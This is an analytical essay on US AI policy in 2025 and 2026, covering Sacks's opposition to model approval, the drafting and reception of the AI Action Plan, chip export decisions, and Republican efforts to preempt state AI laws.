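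In November 2026 a Trump-aligned think tank urged the court not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). If courts accept that reasoning, a company that publicises the dangers of its products will give the government grounds to exclude it, and its competitors will have a reason to say less. Basu found that staff at AI companies had a related fear, that warnings about catastrophic risk would come to sound like opposition to Trump.

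Sacks was still czar when the dispute broke out, but Trump and Hegseth made the accusations and Hegseth signed the notices. The similarity between Sacks's language and Hegseth's shows that officials shared a view of Anthropic, but not that Sacks planned the sanction.

The sanction did not cripple Anthropic. CNBC reported that the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. In May 2026 Michael described Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, as "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. By the next morning the shares had lost most of their first-day gain, and Michael appeared on CNBC to repeat that the company was a supply chain risk. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained that it was "maybe not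 the day to be on CNBC".

Some people who want faster AI development thought the fight with safety advocates was a mistake. In his April 2026 essay *Failing the Future*, Leicht listed it among the old battles against "doomers" that accelerationists were refighting while public opinion turned against them. He argued that a movement that insists there is nothing to fix cannot offer its own remedies, so legislators will adopt someone else's after a serious accident.

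### Sacks's case against government approval

Sacks's attacks on safety advocates' motives drew the most attention, but he also made a policy argument. He acknowledged that the risks of AI were real but objected to giving the government a veto over new models.

Sacks complained most often about delay. In August 2026 he criticised a proposal, which he attributed to Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, for a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for tests while China caught up. In June he had put the American lead at only six to nine months (Moriarty (2026), *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). The White House had considered a 90-day review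 that spring, until Sacks and industry leaders objected. On his estimate, such a review would use up between a third and half of the lead.

That arithmetic holds only if everything stops during the review. A developer can keep training its next model while officials test the current one, so a 90-day wait would delay customers more than research. Queues are still a danger, especially if a small agency has to test many models at once, and Sacks is right that approval for drugs and aircraft often takes years.

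Sacks would rely on product liability, which lets people sue a company after its product has harmed them. In September 2026, after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wrote that if they did not want superintelligence, the simplest course was to agree among themselves not to build it. He accused them of wanting an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and an approval process that would replace liability. He also questioned the independence of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A sympathetic account, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), presented his response as proof that the companies did not need Washington's permission. Sacks told CBS that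 the public reaction was "becoming a panic", and CBS News used his view of who was responsible as its headline, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

Liability needs no new agency, penalises actual harm instead of trying to predict it, and gives companies a reason to be careful about dangers that regulators have not thought of. Many in the safety camp want more of it. But its deterrent effect is limited because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $100 billion takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the most the company can expect to pay is $100 million. The gap disappears for ordinary accidents, but liability alone gives companies far too little reason to guard against the disasters that the safety camp worries about most.

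It also works only if the law keeps companies liable. Leicht noted that in Illinois the industry's call to regulate how AI is used, instead of how it is developed, was a way of seeking a shield against liability. Constantin observed that Europe has taken Sacks's side on this question, since from 9 December 2026 EU law treats standalone software as a product whose maker can be liable even when not at fault. But this rule supplements the AI Act, which already regulates the most capable models.

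His advice to slow down voluntarily also fits awkwardly with his warnings about China. If a three-month review would endanger the American lead, a voluntary slowdown of the same length should too. Sacks could answer that when one company slows down, its American rivals carry on, whereas an approval process delays them all. The companies want an agreement for the same reason, since none wants to fall behind by slowing down alone.

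His most serious objection was censorship. On *All-In* on 7 November 2026, four days after Democrats won control of Congress, he predicted that they would create a federal AI department with power over the release of frontier models. "The regulators give their notes on it," he said, and he expected those notes to cover misinformation and dissent as well as safety. He compared this with the pressure that officials put on social media companies during the Covid-19 pandemic (Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026)). Officials did apply such pressure, and Zuckerberg complained about it to Congress in 2024. Some Democrats do want such an agency. Abdul El-Sayed, the newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for one that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown. An official who can withhold approval for safety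 reasons can also hint at changes he has no right to demand, and a company with billions of dollars at stake will often make them.

A law could reduce the danger by limiting reviewers to listed hazards such as biological weapons, requiring them to publish their reasons and letting companies appeal to a court. Sacks did not explain why such limits would fail. His argument also applies to powers the administration he served had already used. In June, the Commerce Department had issued a directive that forced two of Anthropic's models offline, with about 90 minutes' notice, according to the company, and Sacks had defended it.

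## The AI Action Plan and whose proposals it adopted

On 23 July 2025 the White House released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which Trump's January order on AI had called for. Sacks signed the introduction with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The 28-page plan makes more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies. They include much of the research that the safety camp wanted but almost none of the duties it wanted to place on developers.

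### How the administration wrote the plan

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Kratsios runs, asked the public for ideas on 6 February. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the request was open-ended but mentioned data centres, chips, open-source development and government purchasing. Comments closed on 15 March, and the White House (2025) published more than 10,000 of them in April.

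IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, found that organisations had sent only about 755 of these submissions. Individuals sent the rest, and nearly all of them worried that AI companies were training models on copyrighted work. The plan does not mention copyright. It also omits the national privacy law and the safeguards for high-risk uses that many organisations had requested. Companies and universities also asked the government to back open-source AI, according to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025), and the plan does direct agencies to encourage models that anyone can download and modify.

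Dean Ball, a policy analyst known for criticising SB 1047, was the plan's main drafter. He joined OSTP in mid-April and announced his departure on 11 August, according to MeriTalk. He told Lawfare that OSTP had recruited him largely to lead the drafting. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave after leaving, he said this role mattered because agencies often want incompatible changes to a document, and the person who "holds the pen" decides between them.

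Ball also limited who could comment. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, while White House offices saw the whole text about a month before its release. He feared that wider circulation would lead to leaks and that officials with no stake in a proposal would kill it. He prepared for objections by having an AI model play the part of the agencies.

The draft was about three-quarters of the way to its final form by late April, roughly two weeks after Ball arrived. He had done most of his research before joining the government, and had published his recommendations for the next administration soon after the 2024 election. He read many of the comments and found some extremely useful, especially on power for data centres. But the first full draft came so soon after his arrival that the comments probably refined the plan more than they shaped it.

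In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball called himself "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" but said he still worried about where AI might lead. His main fear was that early rules would lock society into a bad arrangement. Wexler's *Sriram Krishnan is leaving the White House AI job* credits Krishnan, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner who also leaned accelerationist, as a co-writer of the plan. In July 2026 Ball joined OpenAI to lead a team that advises its executives on frontier AI policy, according to Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?*. Elizabeth Kelly had made a similar move to Anthropic.

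### Three pillars and three orders

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three pillars. The first, on innovation, covers deregulation, open models, research, and AI use by companies and government. The second, on infrastructure, covers permits for data centres and chip factories, the power grid, and training for electricians and other workers. The third covers exports of American AI, controls on chips, and the security risks of frontier models.

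The plan identifies slow adoption by large organisations, more than a shortage of good models, as the main obstacle to getting the full benefit of AI. Ball explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan* that few American laws governed frontier development in 2025, so there was little to repeal. He was more interested in older rules that assume a person does the work, such as those that require a human to survey a construction site when a drone could monitor it continuously. This kind of deregulation has little to do with the dispute between the two camps, and many people in the safety camp would support it.

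Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, hosted the launch together with the Hill and Valley Forum, a group that brings technology investors and politicians together (Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*). Trump signed three executive orders that day. The plan is advisory, but the orders bind federal agencies:

- "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.
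- "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" speeds up environmental reviews for large projects and opens federal land to them.
- "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack" sets up a Commerce Department programme to help groups of companies sell chips, models and software abroad as a package. Proposals must comply with export law, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

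IAPP found that only a few organisations prioritised "woke AI" in their comments. The order served the Republican base more than it served investors.

### Ten requests compared with the plan

Companies and advocacy groups published many of their submissions, and *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) summarizes the main points of several. The table lists ten requests from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute. A request counts as "adopted" if the plan recommends action that largely meets it.

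| Request | Who made it | What the plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect developers from conflicting state AI laws | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI | Pressure on states through federal funding, but no preemption | Partly adopted |
| Punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how companies build models | Andreessen Horowitz | No new duties on developers | Adopted |
| Protect the right to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI | Nothing | Absent |
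| Add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 | Anthropic | Faster permits and a better grid, with no target | Partly adopted |
| Speed up the government's own use of AI | OpenAI, Anthropic | Access to frontier models for all federal staff who could benefit | Adopted |
| Build federal capacity to test models for national security risks | Anthropic | Tests led by CAISI, in partnership with developers | Adopted |
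| Tighten controls on chip exports, including Nvidia's H20 | Anthropic | Better enforcement and new controls on chipmaking parts, but nothing on the H20 | Partly adopted |
| Collect better data on AI's economic effects | Anthropic | Studies by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics | Adopted |
| Require an off-switch for advanced systems | Future of Life Institute | Research on control, with no requirement | Absent |
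| Pause development of systems that could escape human control | Future of Life Institute | Nothing | Absent |

A match does not show that a submission caused the matching recommendation. Many groups wanted the government to use more AI, for example, and Kratsios probably needed no persuading. The rows also differ in importance. Andreessen Horowitz would presumably have traded several of the smaller items for full preemption.

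The three proposals were left out for different reasons. Ball limited the plan to actions that agencies could take with their existing legal powers and budgets, which excluded anything Congress would have to pass. Preemption and new copyright rules were therefore unlikely to appear however much the administration favoured them. OpenAI's request was merely postponed, and Trump argued in his launch speech that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it held back innovation. He offered the Future of Life Institute no comparable support, and the pause it requested was incompatible with the plan's stated aim of global dominance.

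### Why the safety camp got research

The plan states that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It recommends a programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control (keeping a system within set limits even if it misbehaves), and robustness against people who try to manipulate it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, would lead the work with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

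Safety researchers have wanted such a programme for years. Bau and McGrath's *AI Action Plan RFI* was a joint submission from interpretability specialists at universities and start-ups, including the chief scientist of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools.

The plan justifies the programme on military grounds. If engineers cannot explain a model's output, they cannot predict its behaviour, and commanders will hesitate to use it where lives are at stake. Ball gave the example of OpenAI's o3 model, which could infer that its user had worked on AI policy in the White House, though nobody knew how that affected its answers. An intelligence analyst would want to know whether a model adjusts its advice to suit the person asking. On this reasoning, safety research speeds up adoption, so an accelerationist plan could include it without contradiction.

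Ball's second reason came from the right's complaints about bias. Conservatives who ask whether a chatbot is "woke" soon need a way to find out what values it has and whether it will behave as intended, questions safety researchers had been working on for years. He noticed that people who would have dismissed such concerns as "lefty doomer stuff" a year earlier were starting to take them seriously, and he thought the Republican Party might eventually suit the AI safety movement better than the Democratic Party.

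Ball's own role probably mattered too. He decided which agency saw which passage, so an official hostile to safety research had few chances to remove it from the plan. Another drafter with the same instructions and military argument available might have left much of it out. Still, the president's senior advisers cleared the text, so they cannot have objected to it strongly.

The plan also justifies its other safety items on national security grounds. It recommends that CAISI work with developers to test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Because America leads in AI, the plan argues, dangers in American models show what its adversaries will soon have. The plan also recommends that agencies prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. Lutnick had assigned CAISI its testing work in June, but the plan added the endorsement of the president's advisers.

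The plan's incident response measures mostly extend existing cybersecurity practice. Agencies would add AI failures to their emergency procedures, and Homeland Security would set up a centre where operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical services share warnings about AI-related threats. Developers would not have to report accidents to the government, which Biden's order had not fully required either.

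Biosecurity is the exception to the voluntary approach. The plan would require any institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. It calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The duty falls on laboratories and DNA suppliers, not on the companies that build AI models. Screening can stop someone from obtaining a pathogen even if a chatbot has told them how to make it, so it protects the public without restricting the chatbot.

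The safety camp's gains consisted of research, voluntary tests and one rule on biology. The plan describes Biden's order as having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and does not replace the order's reporting requirement for developers. The plan also provided no new money, and NIST, which has a role in dozens of its recommendations, had already lost staff and funds that year.

### The clauses aimed at the accelerationists' opponents

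Some recommendations would weaken people who wanted to regulate AI. The most contested one tells the White House budget office to work with agencies that run discretionary AI-related programmes, so that they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding money and limit funding if the state's rules could make that funding less effective. The plan also says Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but it does not define "prudent" or "unduly restrictive". A governor therefore could not know before signing a bill whether it would cost the state a grant.

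Agencies may apply the clause only as existing law allows, and only where Congress has given them discretion over who gets the money. IAPP interpreted it as the closest the White House could come to a ban on state AI laws without Congress, and as a possible warning to state legislators. A related item called for the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules obstructed its work. Trump returned to both ideas in his December 2025 order on state AI laws.

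Another clause called for a review of every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, had begun under Biden, to make sure none relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The plan also asked the commission to reconsider its final orders, which companies normally have to obey for many years. In December 2025 the commission cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that the Biden-era commission had accused of helping users write fake product reviews. It cited the plan as the reason for its review. The case was a favourable one for the administration to start with, because a tool that writes reviews has many honest uses and the two Republican commissioners had objected to the order at the time.

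The plan also keeps NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to identify and reduce risks. Many organisations had told the White House that the framework worked well. NIST would revise it, however, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, the subjects that conservatives disliked most.

Like NIST's new consortium agreement in March, these last two changes hurt consumer advocates and researchers who study discrimination much more than the safety camp. The clause on state funding threatened all three groups, since each had its best chance of passing a law in the states.

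### What the plan promised on chips, and what the administration did

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs. The United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China since 2022. The plan calls access to such chips essential to the economy and the military, and says denying them to adversaries is a matter of national security. It suggests using location checks on chips to detect smuggling, bringing intelligence officials into enforcement, and pressing allies to adopt American controls, with tariffs if necessary. It does not say which chips China may buy.

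In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy and exempted 18 close allies. The AI Now Institute reports that chip and data-centre companies such as Nvidia and Oracle strongly opposed the rule because it closed off large markets. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

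That month the administration also agreed on a framework for very large data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Ball, who worked on the deal, argued that a rich country with big plans for AI should build on American technology before China could offer an alternative, and that it would be reckless to assume China's chip industry would stay behind. He added that the Emirates had agreed to invest similar sums in the United States. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, doubted that China had any chips to spare for the Gulf, in which case Washington could have waited for better terms.

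Chip sales to China itself are harder to reconcile with the plan. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within Biden's export limits. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required licences for it, which effectively stopped sales. On 14 July, nine days before the plan came out, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Trump said in August that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December he agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a far more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue.

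Supporters of H200 sales to China argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware and software, and that the revenue funds Nvidia's next generation of chips. Trump also did not allow Nvidia to sell its newest chips there. But Chinese developers were short of computing power, so each H200 would have helped them directly. The sales might not have made them much more dependent, because Beijing was pushing its own companies to buy Chinese chips. Anthropic, most of the safety camp, and many Republicans who wanted to beat China opposed the sales.

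The policy came under much heavier attack in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes licensing records that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on 19 November. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals are therefore much better evidence of the administration's intentions than of China's computing power.

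Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations of helping China obtain restricted chips.

The Commerce Department responded on 16 November by moving to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies. Members of both parties wanted to go further by adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported them. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Congress had not agreed on a final text by 1 December.

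On chip sales to China, the administration's written policy was closer than its decisions to what the safety camp and the China hawks wanted. Nvidia gained most from the decisions. Accelerationists had no common position on them, since a company that competes with China to train models has reason to fear sales that a chipmaker welcomes.

### How the two camps received it

Ball had expected the press to call the plan reckless, and the warm response surprised him. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, endorsed it on *The Cognitive Revolution*, where Labenz described it as a "broadly accelerationist document" with prudent investments in evaluations and risk assessment.

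Groups that favour safety rules mostly judged the plan's research provisions separately from its political ones. The Federation of American Scientists, which had submitted its own recommendations, praised the sections on interpretability, control and national security risks, but objected to those that would inhibit state regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants safeguards on AI, saw an emerging bipartisan consensus in many provisions. It warned that the funding clause could alienate Republicans who value state autonomy, and that the demand for "objective" models could alienate Democrats worried about bias and misinformation. Anthropic welcomed the plan's similarities to its own submission, criticised the H20 decision and asked for a national standard requiring developers to disclose how they manage risks.

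*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an article from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, supported cutting red tape but listed interpretability and model behaviour among the gaps where Washington might need to do more. The complaint is odd because the plan itself devotes a section to interpretability, but it does show that concern about poorly understood models extended beyond the safety camp.

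The sharpest criticism came from Trump's own side, in a Compact article by Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. He argued that the plan had made the race to surpass human abilities "a state project", which put people who wanted to protect families and workers in opposition to their own government. The plan promises to put workers first and recommends retraining and a research hub on AI and jobs, but Toscano wanted families, churches and unions to have a place in the decisions themselves. He proposed a White House working group on technology and the family, and a labour summit to which the president would invite union leaders.

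### What agencies had carried out

Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin. Ball was less sure. He told Statecraft that agencies tend to act on instructions with a deadline, or on anything the president is about to discuss in public, and most of the recommendations met neither condition.

Agencies moved fairly quickly on several items that promoted AI or removed rules. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles government purchasing, opened a site where agencies could try models from several companies. In September OSTP asked businesses which federal regulations were holding AI back. The Commerce Department started the export programme in October, and the budget office issued its guidance on "unbiased" models in December, three weeks late. The National Science Foundation announced a network of automated laboratories,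 and Ball put the cost at $100 million.

Some of the safety and security work went ahead too. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 as the plan directed, including by checking whether they repeated Chinese Communist Party positions. The government was slower on DNA screening, the one area where the plan required enforcement. Trump had told OSTP in May 2025 to revise the existing framework within 90 days, and OSTP missed the deadline.

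Ball considered the intelligence agencies' monitoring of Chinese laboratories among the hardest items to implement, and he also expected trouble with high-security data centres and a Pentagon testing ground for autonomous vehicles. He left because he thought he was better at writing policy than at getting agencies to follow it. Lynne Parker, Kratsios's deputy, left at about the same time (FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan*). When Kratsios testified in January 2026, the House Science Committee's charter (2026) still included a question about how his office was coordinating the work with other agencies. By the middle of that year, Sacks had stepped down as czar and Krishnan had announced that he was leaving.

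## The attempt to block state AI laws and the Republican split

By the summer of 2025, no federal rule required AI companies to report on the dangers of their frontier models. States could still pass one, and California alone could reach most of the leading American developers because they are headquartered there, so state law was the safety camp's best remaining way to get binding rules. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had asked the White House that March for protection from state AI laws, and the administration and its allies in Congress spent the next year and a half trying to provide it.

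The industry's main argument against state AI laws is their cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. The association's president, Matt Schruers, complains of laws that make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. He thinks small firms suffer most from such conflicts (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The group also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from the faster adoption it assumes. The complaint about conflicting laws is fair for chatbots and deepfakes,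 which many states regulate. It is weaker for frontier safety, where the main laws come from California, New York and Illinois, and California's and New York's are now very similar.

### Ten years in a budget bill

On 22 May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", by a single vote. A little-noticed clause barred states for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

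Republicans put the clause in a budget bill because most other bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and they held only 53 seats. A budget bill can pass by simple majority, but the Byrd rule limits it to budget matters, and a plain ban on state laws is hard to present that way. Cruz's committee therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Reason reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted it after the committee specified that it would not put all of the programme's $42 billion at risk.

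The money still at stake was about $500 million for AI infrastructure, an average of $10 million a state. California could have refused its share and kept its laws. But opponents doubted that the condition would stay limited to that money, and Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, objected that states would have to choose between broadband and safety laws.

On the last weekend of June, Cruz agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child safety online, deceptive practices and the unauthorised use of a person's name or likeness. But even an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems (Goodwin, *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*, 2025). A law written to stop chatbots from harming children burdens chatbots, so courts would have had to decide in each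 case whether the burden was undue.

Steve Bannon and other populists complained to Blackburn's office, and she withdrew from the deal on 30 June. Early the next morning the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell that removed the moratorium.

### Why the vote was so lopsided

The margin greatly exaggerates the opposition, because supporters of the moratorium had nothing to gain by voting for it once it was sure to lose. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause he had championed, and the one senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, had just announced his retirement.

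The contest before the vote was much closer. Democrats and their allies had 47 seats, so they needed four Republicans. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had already rebelled, and Blackburn became the fourth. Cruz told reporters that the compromise would have "passed easily" if she had not backed out, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" (PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbied against it, thought it lacked the votes. Either way, Trump wanted the whole bill by 4 July. The Senate passed it later on the day of the AI vote only because Vance broke a tie, so Republican leaders could not risk the president's tax cuts for a clause about AI.

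The objectors had several reasons:

- **Child safety.** Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared losing a law her legislature had just passed to protect children, with no regular session for two years in which to replace it.
- **Artists.** Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which country musicians supported, restricts the use of AI to copy a performer's voice without consent.
- **Federalism.** Paul thought the clause would stop states from experimenting. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other Republican governors. They endorsed Trump's goal of AI dominance but not the loss of their power to protect citizens.
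- **Distrust of technology companies.** Blackburn said the compromise could let them go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*.

Catastrophic risk played little part in the moratorium's defeat. Cantwell's examples of issues states could act on were robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). No state yet had a frontier safety law for a senator to defend. Safety groups such as Beall's and Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied against the moratorium and gained a great deal from its defeat, but they probably could not have won four Republican votes with warnings about rogue AI.

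The conservative side of the coalition was also well prepared. Toscano's article in Compact attributes this to campaigns against social media, phones in schools and online pornography, which had already won dozens of state laws and a Supreme Court ruling in favour of age checks. The moratorium therefore threatened many people who had never joined the AI dispute but already had their own organisations and laws to defend. A June poll by Toscano's employer, the Institute for Family Studies, found that Trump voters opposed the moratorium two to one. In September the institute asked voters to choose between protecting children from chatbots and advancing the industry, and they chose protecting children nine to one. The June figure is more useful because the September question almost dictates its answer, though both polls come from an institute that campaigned against the moratorium.

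### The party's investors and its populists

The moratorium deepened the divide between the investors and populists Vance had tried to reconcile. Woolf puts Musk, Andreessen, Peter Thiel and congressional allies such as Cruz on one side, and Bannon, Greene and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson on the other. The two sides had quarrelled over skilled immigration before the inauguration, when the activist Laura Loomer attacked Sriram Krishnan's appointment to the White House.

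Some of the populist case against AI is religious. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's *War Room* podcast, calls trying to build something greater than the human mind one of "the most blasphemous endeavors". Brendan Steinhauser, a former campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks many evangelicals object because God gave humans a special place in creation. These objections are closer to the safety camp's fear of superintelligence than worries about deepfakes are, though the reasoning is entirely different. Other Christians were less hostile. A group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly".

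Leicht persuasively explains why the investors could dominate the White House and still lose in Congress. They offered Trump expertise, money and business connections, which earned them control of policies that few voters followed. Unlike the Christian right, they did not bring voters in states that Republicans needed, so members of Congress had little reason to fear them once an issue became prominent. He thinks this is partly why the "tech right" did not fight harder when the moratorium began to lose.

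Leicht also uses this to explain why Sacks attacked effective altruists. Dismissing fears about jobs or children with the same scorn would have provoked Republican senators, none of whom belonged to the safety camp. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Sacks also had a long-running quarrel with Anthropic, but it does explain why he chose the opponents who most shared his optimism about technology.

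Hawley moved closest to the safety camp. In September 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill requiring developers to submit advanced AI systems for Energy Department testing before release, including for loss of human control. Leicht warned safety advocates against relying on such bills, because a senator opposing his own administration's policy can propose things he would never have to carry out. Leicht also expected populists in power to slow useful AI to protect jobs, and to understand the technology less well than the investors did.

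### The December order

In November 2025 Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They used the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump publicly called for a single federal standard, but the final text, released in early December, left preemption out. The second attempt was harder than the first because the defence bill needs Democratic votes in the Senate.

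Trump turned to his own powers on 11 December. The order he signed argues that 50 sets of rules are hardest on start-ups, that some states make companies build ideological bias into their models, and that some laws regulate conduct beyond a state's borders. It gives federal agencies four main tasks:

- The attorney general must create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws.
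- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws and, as far as the law allows, deny those states the remaining broadband money that is not for building networks.
- Agencies must consider giving discretionary grants only to states that have no conflicting AI law or that agree not to enforce it while they receive the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must examine whether federal rules on disclosure and deception can override state ones.

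The order made Sacks's office an adviser on almost all of this work. It also directed him and Michael Kratsios to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. These exemptions addressed several of the objections that had defeated the moratorium. But they applied only to the draft bill, so the task force remained free to challenge a child-safety law.

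VanDruff and Gorecki (2025) point out in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* that the order does not itself preempt any state law. A president cannot cancel a state law, so the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law. The argument based on interstate commerce is weaker than it looks, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, though nearly all the farmers it affected were in other states. The funding threat, like the similar clause in the AI Action Plan, applies only where Congress has let agencies choose who gets the money.

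### Colorado, Minnesota and the Federal Trade Commission

The task force's first target was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, an anti-discrimination law rather than a frontier safety law. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and the like. Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, claiming that the law would force it to retrain its Grok model to express the state's idea of fairness (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026)). The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the equal protection guarantee by making companies guard against unintended disparities while allowing discrimination that promotes diversity. The intervention appears to have been the government's first attempt under the order to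 strike down a state AI law, according to Brenner (2026), in *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

Colorado replaced its AI law before any court ruled. The new version, which Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed on 14 May, is based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The lawsuit added pressure weeks before the original law was due to take effect, but it was not the only reason for the change. Polis had voiced doubts about the original when he signed it, the legislature had already postponed it, and employers had been lobbying for changes.

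In August the department backed xAI again, against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). It filed a statement of interest, which gives the court the government's view without making the government a party to the case. Blackburn and Paxton had warned of this kind of case. The year before, Congress had passed a law against fake intimate images, with Melania Trump's support.

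The order had given the FTC until March 2026 to explain when its ban on deception overrides state law, but the commission published only a proposal, in July. The FTC's theory is that a state law requiring a company to alter a model's truthful answers forces the company to deceive its customers. Miller and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns*, found that even some supporters of preemption thought the proposal might not work or might threaten free speech. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) argues that the document mostly claims new power for the FTC over AI companies and hardly makes a case for preemption. The theory also would not apply to a law that requires a developer to publish a safety plan, since such a law does not change the model's answers.

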